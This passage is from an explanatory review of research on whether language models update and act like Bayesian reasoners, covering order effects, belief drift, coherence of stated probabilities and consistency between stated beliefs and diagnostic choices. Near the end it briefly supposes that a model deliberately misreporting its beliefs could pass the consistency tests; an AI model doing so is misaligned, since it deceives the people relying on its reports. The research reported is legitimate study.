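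| Gaussian, mean 0 | Half as many as in the prompt | Often passed |
| Clinical | Half as many as in the prompt | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

GPT-3.5 passed the test on Gaussian data with a mean of −1, but its forecasts were still wrong, since the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who accepts that the variance is 1 must generate numbers with a variance slightly above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance.

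Falck and colleagues measured T₃ only for fair coins and short paths, where the models had roughly satisfied the martingale property. As the prompt grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian reference.

The failures on long paths are weaker evidence about inference than those on short paths, because errors can build up during generation. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, for example by slipping into a repetitive pattern, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues kept most paths short and removed outliers for this reason. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) describes a similar build-up when a model generates a long list of numbers from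 a distribution stated in the prompt. The model has nothing to infer in that task, so the errors must come from generation itself. The Gaussian and clinical failures are harder to explain this way because they occurred on short paths.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall. They were also the only models with instruction tuning, which fits the evidence that later training can damage calibration. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, which brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, but it still failed some of the checks.

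Transformers can do much better when their training data are exchangeable. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a small transformer on flips of coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform prior. They gave it 32 flips containing five 1s and estimated the coin's bias from each sequence of flips it generated. The distribution of these estimates closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior or, when the prompt was empty, the prior.

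### Repeats on newer models

All of the models that Falck and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In the closest repeat, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible, and recorded the exact probability of every option at each step. On a commonsense question, the average forecast of Llama 3.1 8B drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in networks designed for Bayesian prediction, whose forecasts narrowed slightly over the first few steps, then stayed stable.

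Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief but reaches it only after this "burn-in". Their accuracy figures cast doubt on this. Llama 3.1 8B got 78% of the common-sense questions right when asked directly, but only 50% when they took its most frequent answer over a long run. When the prompt already contained five ordinary answers to the question, accuracy returned to 78% and most of the drift disappeared. The drift had therefore moved the model away from the right answers, although the instruction to answer repeatedly may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

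Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to make their early forecasts match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. They stress that less drift does not guarantee better calibration. Compared with asking directly, putting five answers in the prompt lowered the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.13 on a set of general-knowledge questions but raised it from 0.11 to 0.20 on the common-sense questions.

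Studies of larger models from 2026 have looked at the order of the material in the prompt instead. The problem has been known since at least 2021, when Lu and colleagues found that rearranging the examples in a prompt could reduce excellent text classification to random guessing. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models that accept both images and text. They asked each model every question with its answer options, passages, documents or images in six different orders, and measured how often the answer changed at least once. The rate was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 62% for the smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B.

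Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Paruchuri and colleagues repeated prompts in the same order for two Gemini models, and the answers changed substantially less often than when the order changed. They didn't run this check for Claude or ChatGPT. A few of the changes may also be reasonable, because search engines list the most relevant documents first and the order of results can therefore be informative. But the order of multiple-choice options is rarely informative, and the three leading models still changed their answers to between 9% and 13% of those questions.

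Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, found much larger effects with long prompts. They gave 15 models 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels was more common. The more common label applied to 55% of the items. Chen and colleagues kept only items that two of the models could label correctly on their own, then arranged the same items in seven ways. Accuracy differed between the best and worst arrangements by at least 40 percentage points for every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about 90 points for some.

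Accuracy was generally highest when the items with the majority label came first. The researchers read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, and 72% dealt mainly with items from the beginning, usually stopping within the first 200. This looks more like a failure to read the data than an incoherent belief. Someone who read only the first tenth of the list could update perfectly on it and still give the wrong answer. The result is equally bad for a user, and prompting the models to consider every item did not reliably help.

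### Which Bayesian the test refutes

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in large language models is not Bayesian, but their results only count against a Bayesian that is certain the data are exchangeable. A Bayesian that is unsure of this can also fail the test, like the predictor that gave some probability to the record of coin flips having been sorted.

If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, today's forecast for patient 100 equals the average of tomorrow's forecasts for patient 100. The martingale property also requires the forecasts for patients 51 and 100 to be equal, which a Bayesian has reason to accept only if they regard the patients as interchangeable. Suppose a statistician is 90% sure that the drug works for 60% of patients throughout the trial, but sees a 10% chance that the success rate will fall to 40% for the last 25 patients because the clinic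 will have run out of mild cases. Their forecast is 0.60 for patient 51 and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for patient 100. Because these forecasts differ, the statistician would fail the test given enough generated paths.

Falck and colleagues consider the related possibility that a model holds a belief about what kind of task it is doing and updates it after each observation. They acknowledge that the theory of Xie and colleagues does not strictly assume exchangeable data, although it makes similar predictions under its other assumptions. For the models that failed, the test rules out reasoning like a Bayesian who is certain that order is irrelevant, but not reasoning like the statistician in the example.

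Sensitivity to order can be correct. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment with independent trials, but did change them in another where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

A more complicated prior is still a weak defence of the models that Falck and colleagues tested. The prompts stated that the data were independent, so a Bayesian would have to distrust the prompt to behave as the models did. That distrust could be reasonable, since people often write down "random" sequences that aren't random, but it doesn't obviously explain a steady drift towards 1. It also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little, since a Bayesian who ignored the stated variance and estimated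 it from 100 observations would usually get a variance near 1.

Falck and colleagues also argue about T₃ that GPT-3.5's overconfidence after a few flips would require a strong prior concentrated near the true bias. Such a prior should have kept GPT-3.5's uncertainty low after many flips too, but by then its uncertainty was higher than the reference predictor's. This is evidence against unusual priors over the coin's bias, but not against every model in which order matters.

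For the drug company, it makes little difference whether a failing model isn't doing Bayesian inference or is doing it with the wrong assumptions. The company knows that its patients are exchangeable, so it needs forecasts that don't depend on the order of the patients' data.

### Putting a price on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability, but argue that the important question is how much this worsens their predictions. The current version of their paper measures the increase in log loss, using the identity that a predictor's expected extra loss is its KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast.

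Let b be the Bayesian forecast, which is the same for every order of the examples. Let q_g be the model's forecast when the examples are in order g, and let q̄ be the average of these forecasts over all the orders. Then

average over g of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J, where J ≥ 0.

The left side is the expected extra loss from using a single random order. The first term on the right is the extra loss that would remain after averaging the forecasts over orders, and J is the part that averaging would remove. J can't be negative because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It is zero if the order doesn't affect the forecast.

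For example, suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.5, and the model gives 0.3 with half of the orders and 0.7 with the other half. The average forecast matches the Bayesian one, so KL(b‖q̄) is zero. The forecast from each order loses about 0.126 bits, all of which is J. This model would be Bayesian "in expectation", as the title puts it, but not for any individual prompt.

Chlon and colleagues measured the extra loss for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In the regression tasks, the models had to predict the next digit in a list of inputs and noisy outputs.

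| Task | Examples in prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, extra bits | Qwen2.5 14B, extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 256 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Four symbols | 256 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Regression, one input | 100 | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Regression, two inputs | 100 | 0.318 | 0.325 |

These losses are for a single prediction. For the coins and the symbols, the researchers first mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the model's own, which limits the penalty for extreme probabilities. The coin losses are small compared with 1 bit, the loss from a completely uninformed forecast of a fair coin. The regression losses are roughly 7 to 30 times as large, and the bigger model did no better than the smaller one. The regression losses fell as the prompts grew. With one input, the 7B model's extra loss was 0.388 bits after 25 examples, about three times its loss after 100.

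A low loss relative to a Bayesian doesn't show that a model is Bayesian if another method makes nearly the same forecasts. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a predictor that uses the raw frequency of each outcome. After four coin flips, the 7B model's order-averaged forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones by 0.134 bits. This advantage fell to 0.007 bits after 16 flips and had vanished by 256, where the two methods agree almost exactly. So we can't tell from the figures of 0.020 and 0.011 bits whether the models were following Bayes' rule or just counting.

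The result for short prompts is more informative, but the raw frequency is a weak baseline there. In about half of the four-flip prompts, it assigned zero probability to one side of the coin before the researchers mixed in the uniform forecast. Adding one imaginary observation of each outcome avoids this and gives the same forecasts as a uniform Bayesian prior. After four flips, the models were only slightly closer to the researchers' own Bayesian reference than to these forecasts, and after 64 they were about equally close to both.

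Chlon and colleagues also looked for the source of the order effects. Transformers receive a signal marking each token's position. When the researchers restarted the position numbers at the start of each example, the variation between orders in Qwen2.5 7B fell to about a twentieth of its original size, but log loss rose slightly. In a different task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Language models need information about order to process text, so developers can't simply remove this signal.

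### Relying on a single answer

Some of the errors in Chlon and colleagues' results are much larger than the averages they report. In the coin experiment, the 7B model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by about 0.04 on average, but by 0.243 in the worst of the 256 prompts. For the 14B model, the largest gap was 0.227. If the Bayesian forecast is 0.50 and the model's is 0.74, the extra loss is about 0.19 bits, and one such prompt in 256 adds less than 0.001 bits to the average. But someone who acts only when the probability is above 0.6 would wrongly act on the model's forecast for that prompt.

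Small average losses also allow large differences between orders. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the forecasts for two random orders is at most twice the average extra loss, measured with natural logarithms. For a coin, a loss of 0.020 bits therefore allows a typical (root-mean-square) difference of up to 17 percentage points in the probability of heads. The actual differences may be much smaller.

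Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on 1,200 ordinary exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, giving each question with eight worked examples in 16 different orders. Averaging the forecasts over the orders raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Of the 359 questions that the averaged forecasts got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order and 40 right in at least one. A person who asks once can't tell whether their question is one of those 40. Asking again with the examples shuffled would multiply the computation and correct only errors caused by order.

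The range of models is also narrow. The main results come from the two Qwen2.5 models, with some further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, and all three date from 2024. Paruchuri and colleagues found order effects in larger models from 2026, but they measured changed answers, which can't be converted into extra log loss.

Chlon and colleagues measured one prediction at a time, but the drug company needs 50 in a row. Suppose a model loses 0.020 bits on each generated patient compared with the right Bayesian forecast. Over 50 patients, the losses add up to 1 bit. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability that the new drug wins the completed trial could then be wrong by up to 59 percentage points. The true error would probably be far smaller, but a low loss on single predictions doesn't rule out an error that large. A model can therefore predict the next observation almost as well as a Bayesian,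 as Chlon and colleagues report, and still drift over long paths, as Falck and colleagues found.

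## How large language models revise beliefs as evidence accumulates

Tests that change the order of the evidence show whether a model's forecasts fit some Bayesian prior, but not whether the forecasts move by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Researchers measure this movement mainly by reading the probabilities a model gives to the next token as examples accumulate in the prompt, or by asking the model to state a probability.

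A model's next-word probabilities can disagree with the probability it writes when asked. Suppose a prompt lists 20 coin flips, 14 of them heads. A model might give "heads" a probability of 0.90 as the next word in the list, but write (14 + 1)/(20 + 2) ≈ 0.68 when asked for the chance of heads. The written answer would show that the model can apply a formula, but it would not be evidence about the model's forecasts when it continues a text. Wang and Holmes's measures of uncertainty use sampled continuations, so they depend on those forecasts.

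### Coin flips and fading evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured next-token probabilities for small open models. They began with 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated figure somewhat better, mainly for coins that always landed the same way.

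Example coin flips in the prompt improved the models' forecasts more than descriptions of the coin did. Three flips brought the forecasts much closer to the coin's true bias, but a gap remained even after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

Gupta and colleagues gave eight models 100 flips from a coin that changed halfway from 75% heads to 25%, and fitted a Bayesian calculation in which old evidence fades. After each flip, the calculation multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ, then adds 1 to the count for the new result. Standard Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias has γ = 1. The fitted γ was below 0.5 for four of the eight models, which suggests a larger departure from standard updating than the slight discount Gupta and colleagues describe.

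Instruction tuning lowered γ from 0.88 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also lowered γ for Gemma 2 2B but raised it for Mistral 7B, from 0.69 to 0.91. If a coin lands tails many times in a row and then heads once, the fitted calculation gives the next flip a 12% chance of heads with γ = 0.88 and 53% with γ = 0.47. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who had seen 50 tails and one head would put the chance at 4%.

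Discounting old flips is reasonable if the coin might change, as this one did. But with γ = 0.47, the total weight of all past flips is less than two, which would suit only a coin that changes almost constantly. Discounting also makes the order of the flips matter, so these results are compatible with the failures Falck and colleagues found.

In this experiment, model size made no clear difference to the priors across a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model was often worse at using the examples.

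Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found a different pattern in seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They revealed 100 coin flips one at a time and, after each, asked the model to predict the next as heads or tails. The larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases, but their predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 100%, while those of small models often stayed too close to 50%.

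Samanta and colleagues interpret the probability a model assigns to "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. But training a model to give good answers can turn its token probabilities into a policy for choosing answers. The best policy here is to choose the more likely side every time, which could also explain the extreme values.

### A formula for belief after many examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied a less artificial kind of evidence in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a given statement was something it would say, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The prompt first gave up to 128 similar questions, with answers that fitted a persona such as a psychopath. With enough examples, the model switched to answering as the persona would.

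They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations to make some behaviour more likely. Their formula combines the two influences:

log odds of the persona = b + k N^(1−α) + a m,

where N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the log odds before any examples, k and α describe how evidence accumulates, and a describes the effect of steering. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

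Suppose b = −4, k = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The probability of the persona's answer is 2% with no examples, 12% with four, 50% with 16, 88% with 36 and 98% with 64. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to nine.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule for two hypotheses, that the persona applies or that it doesn't. The rule adds the log of the prior odds to the log of the evidence. If every example provided the same amount of evidence, as in the simplest Bayesian model, α would be 0, and the language model in this illustration would reach the halfway point after four examples. Bigelow and colleagues include α because earlier work found that evidence accumulates more slowly than that.

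The formula closely predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths that were not used to fit its constants. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas. It was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which needed fewer examples to switch. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the 8B model would switch, with a correlation of 0.97.

The predictions were for new steering strengths on the same tasks, which is much easier than predicting behaviour on a new task. The formula also worked for other kinds of task once the researchers fitted it to them. The correlation was 0.96 when the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show. The formula fails when steering is very strong, because the answers then approach 50% however many examples the prompt contains.

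The good fit is limited evidence that the models are Bayesian, because many learning methods produce an S-shaped curve and the researchers estimated the prior from the behaviour they wanted to explain. The more distinctive result is that the effects of steering and examples add up in log odds, as changes in the prior and the evidence should under Bayesian inference.

### Stated probabilities and base rates

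Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether the probabilities that models state obey the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of rain and no rain should add up to 1. The models' answers often broke the rules, in ways that resembled human errors. When the researchers asked for the same judgement repeatedly, the answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do.

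Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation based on the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. In this theory, people imagine a few cases, count how often the event occurs and adjust the result towards one half. Suppose someone imagines five cases, then adds one in which the event occurs and one in which it doesn't. If the event's true probability is 0.2, their estimate will average (1 + 1)/7 ≈ 0.29. If they instead split the event into two separate possibilities of 0.1 each, their estimate for each will average (0.5 + 1)/7 ≈ 0.21, for a total of about 0.43.

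An incoherent set of answers could therefore come from a partly Bayesian process. The pattern of variation only weakly supports this, because any scale from 0 to 1 leaves less room for variation near the ends.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, examined base rates, the frequencies that should inform a prior. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude. Vitali and Banaji then told the models that one of the two had performed surgery, and the models revised their estimates. The models also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

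The models' revised estimates were close to what Bayes' rule implied, but this shows little about how well they weigh base rates against evidence. In at least 99% of conversations, the models answered that 0% of nurses perform surgery. Given that answer, whoever performed surgery must be the doctor, so the correct posterior is 100% whatever the prior.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude had already stated the percentages for doctors and nurses, it gave a posterior of exactly 100% in all 210 conversations. When it was asked for those percentages last, its median posterior was 95%, which contradicts the 0% it usually went on to state. Stating a number seems to have made Claude's later answers consistent with it.

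The "hypocrisy" in the title comes from a further test, in which someone judges that a man is more likely to be a doctor than a woman when both have performed surgery. Both models rated this judgement very poorly, though Vitali and Banaji argue that it resembles the models' own use of base rates. But if nurses never perform surgery, both people are certainly doctors and the judgement is wrong. The models' low accuracy ratings are consistent with their other answers.

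### Drift towards the first opinion

A model that reasons before it answers can revise its stated opinion along the way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether those revisions are predictable. Since a Bayesian's belief should stay the same on average, the starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. The score is the slope M in the regression

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

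A positive score M means that reasoning tends to reinforce the model's initial opinion. With M = 0.10, for example, a model that starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.4 on another will, on average, move 0.04 further upwards on the first than on the second.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 per step for forecasts, 0.10 for values and 0.09 for papers. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, the scores were mostly close to zero or negative.

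A separate model estimated these beliefs by reading each reasoning step and rating how confident it sounded. They are not token probabilities or numbers that the tested models stated. Independent errors in the ratings can't explain the result, because an overestimated starting belief would tend to be followed by an apparent fall, which lowers the score. Writing style is a more plausible alternative explanation, since a model that opens cautiously and concludes firmly would get a positive score even if its belief never changed.

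However, the score seems to measure more than style. Forecasts were less accurate in settings where the score was further from zero. When the score was near zero, forecasts were slightly better than answering 50% every time, and when it was around 0.04, they were worse than that. He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, although they tested one, DeepSeek R1, which had positive scores in all three subjects.

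### Explicit calculation in recent models

Newer models are much better at working out a posterior in writing. *Who is More Bayesian: Humans or ChatGPT?* (2025) found that on a simple two-way classification task, GPT-3.5 did worse than people, GPT-4 about as well, and GPT-4o better. The models' written answers explain these results, since GPT-3.5 mostly didn't reason in a Bayesian way, GPT-4 had the right concept, and GPT-4o calculated the posterior accurately.

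Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of records, each with up to five yes-or-no features, and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed perfectly when they reasoned before answering. As the number of features grew, they began to make errors in their stated beliefs.

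The researchers built each list so that the frequency of the outcome in matching records equalled the correct answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score by counting accurately, without using a prior. In the harder cases, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, and the prompt didn't reveal this. When Sun and colleagues compared the models' answers with a reference that accounted for which features were present, the errors shrank, so some of the errors may have come from the models making a different assumption about the data.

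The most informative test of late-2026 models is by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*. It uses the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely the situations are. In one example, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close. There is a 0.258 probability that one of them, the Gazette, is a careful source. The plant has a 0.114 probability of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

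0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared the direct answer with the answer implied by the parts. The table gives the average gap in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The persistent gap is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the inconsistency left after removing variation due to wording.

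| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error against the true answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

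The two most coherent models were within about two percentage points on average. The persistent gap differed significantly from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, either across models or across wordings of the same question.

On the simpler problems that stated every probability, all the models had tiny gaps, because the task was only arithmetic. The gaps were larger when the prompt used words such as "usually", because a model then has to choose its own numbers and make them compatible across conversations that share no memory. On the hardest problems of this kind, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku.

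Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average gap, partly because the researcher's hidden numbers for words like "usually" may differ from the model's. But a large gap is a useful warning of error, because a user can calculate it without knowing the right answer. For each model, answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with gaps below 0.1.

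These results are good evidence that the best current models can reason coherently about probabilities when they write out their reasoning, but they are not evidence about the next-token probabilities that Gupta and colleagues measured, which come before any written calculation.

### Learning what a user wants

Many practical tasks require a model to use evidence without being asked for a probability. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then learned which the user preferred. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. There were 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for an exact Bayesian assistant to track the probability of each.

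The Bayesian assistant's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Most of the language models barely improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45% to 58%. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor extending the task from five rounds to 30 helped much.

The researchers then trained three smaller models on conversations between users and the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. For comparison, they trained copies on conversations in which the assistant always gave the right answer. They tested both versions on flights and on two new tasks, recommending hotels and recommending real products from a shopping site. Each cell gives the final accuracy before training, after training on right answers, and after training on the Bayesian assistant's answers.

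| Model | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 61%, 76% | 37%, 53%, 66% | 54%, 61%, 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38%, 62%, 75% | 41%, 56%, 65% | 59%, 63%, 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 53%, 68% | 36%, 48%, 59% | 43%, 66%, 69% |

Training on the right answers worked less well than training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses. By the log-loss argument, enough training on users' actual choices should also lead to Bayesian forecasts. But the training set had only ten conversations per simulated user, and two users who made the same choice in the first round may want different flights in the second. The right answers are therefore very noisy, while the Bayesian assistant's best guess depends only on what it has seen so far.

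Additional training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 38% to 75% without adding parameters, and the model overtook one from the same family almost nine times its size. The smaller model therefore already had the capacity to approximate Bayesian updating well, but its original training hadn't taught it to do so on this task. Among models without this additional training, the larger Llama was 20 points more accurate than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma was only 3 points more accurate than its smaller counterpart. High capacity alone is therefore a poor reason to assume that a model updates well on a particular task.

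In the coin-flip tests, the priors were poor and the updating was better. Tests with 500 human participants showed the reverse. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but only the trained models improved as they learned about the individual.

Qiu and colleagues mainly measured the models' choices, which may not have been based on accurate probabilities. After training on the Bayesian assistant's answers, the models made the same choice as the assistant about 80% of the time. The researchers also asked models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 and had a program choose flights from the ratings. The program generally chose better than the models did, so the models could report more about the user's preferences than they used in their own recommendations.

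## Whether models' choices fit their stated beliefs

To test whether models act on the beliefs they report, some researchers ask them for probabilities and also have them choose between actions. Expected-utility maximisation is a testable hypothesis about behaviour in these experiments, because the researchers fix the options beforehand and can vary the stakes.

### One choice fits many beliefs

Suppose a model has to decide whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. If it gives the disease a probability of p, and missing the disease is r times as costly as an unnecessary test, it minimises expected loss by screening when

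r × p/(1 − p) > 1.

A model that screens the patient might rate the disease as unlikely but a missed case as far worse than a needless test (p = 0.10, r = 20), or rate the disease as likely and the two errors as equally bad (p = 0.60, r = 1). Observing its decisions about more patients doesn't show which, because doubling the odds of disease for every patient and halving r leaves every decision the same. A model that exaggerates risks can therefore make the same decisions as one that gives more weight to missed cases.

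A richer set of choices leaves fewer possible explanations of a model's behaviour. Savage's theorem recovers a unique probability function, but it requires preferences among all possible acts, which nobody can collect. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends theorems that apply to a limited number of choices, including one by Echenique and Saito. Suppose a model divides a budget between claims that pay $1 if it rains and claims that pay $1 if it stays dry. Rain claims then become relatively more expensive, and the model buys more of them and fewer dry claims. No fixed belief about rain can explain this change if the model maximises expected utility and each extra dollar is worth no more to it than the last.

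A model that passes every test of this kind behaves as if it had some belief and some utility function, but the tests don't identify a unique pair. Andrews stresses that the belief and the utility function could both be terrible. To learn more, researchers have to ask the model for its probabilities, tell it what the stakes are, or both.

### Two tests of a stated belief

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues give a model evidence about a patient and ask how likely the patient is to have a condition. In a separate conversation, they give it the same evidence and ask what it would do. They test whether the model behaves like a perturbed utility maximiser, which trades expected utility against a penalty on its choice probabilities. This allows for some randomness in its choices, and the authors don't assume a particular utility function. If the stated probability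 is the belief such an agent acts on, its choices must pass two tests.

A model passes the sufficiency test if, once we know the probability it stated, its action doesn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 100 of them, of whom 45 are ill, and rules it out in the other 100, of whom 15 are ill. The model fails the test because it must have used information that its answer of 30% left out. An inaccurate belief alone would not fail the test. If half of the patients in each group were ill, the stated 30% would be wrong, but knowing the model's diagnosis would not help us predict who was ill.

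The test assumes that utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, so a reasonable preference can look like a hidden belief. For example, a model might treat a missed diagnosis as worse in young patients and so diagnose them more readily. If its stated probabilities were also too high for young patients, its actions would predict who was ill even among patients with the same stated probability. Yamin and colleagues accept this, on the grounds that no observation could distinguish such a preference from a belief.

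The monotonicity test requires actions to shift consistently as the stated probability rises. Let q_a(p) be the probability of action a when the stated belief is p, and let d_a be the utility of that action if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. Then

Σ q_a(p) d_a

must never fall as p rises. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring the decision, and that a model behaves as follows.

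| Stated probability | Diagnoses | Defers | Rules out | Sum with d = 0.5 for deferring | Sum with d = 0.9 for deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If the utility of deferring is d = 0.5, the sum falls at the end, but if d = 0.9, it rises throughout. Since nobody knows the model's utilities, the test searches every possible value of d and reports a violation only if none makes the sum rise throughout.

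Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, some agent of essentially this kind could have produced the same data while holding the stated belief. This doesn't prove that the model holds that belief. A model that reports and acts at random would pass the sufficiency test, and a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass both.

### The size of the violations

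The experiments covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the children's cases came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, and in each case a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues used the stated probability alone to predict who was ill, then added the model's action as a second predictor. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced squared error.

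| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, which is fair on average but not for heart disease. The near-zero figures for diabetes are less reassuring than they look, because models given these clinical tasks sometimes defer almost every time, and an action that hardly ever varies can't carry much information.

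The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, actions clearly shifted in one direction as the stated probability rose. Another six were compatible with monotonicity, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated it.

The stated probabilities also violated the law of total probability, usually by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the same data. The models whose actions best fitted their beliefs weren't consistently the most coherent by this measure. An agent can act in line with incoherent beliefs, so Potash's measure of coherence can't substitute for a test of actions.

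### One belief behind sixteen answers

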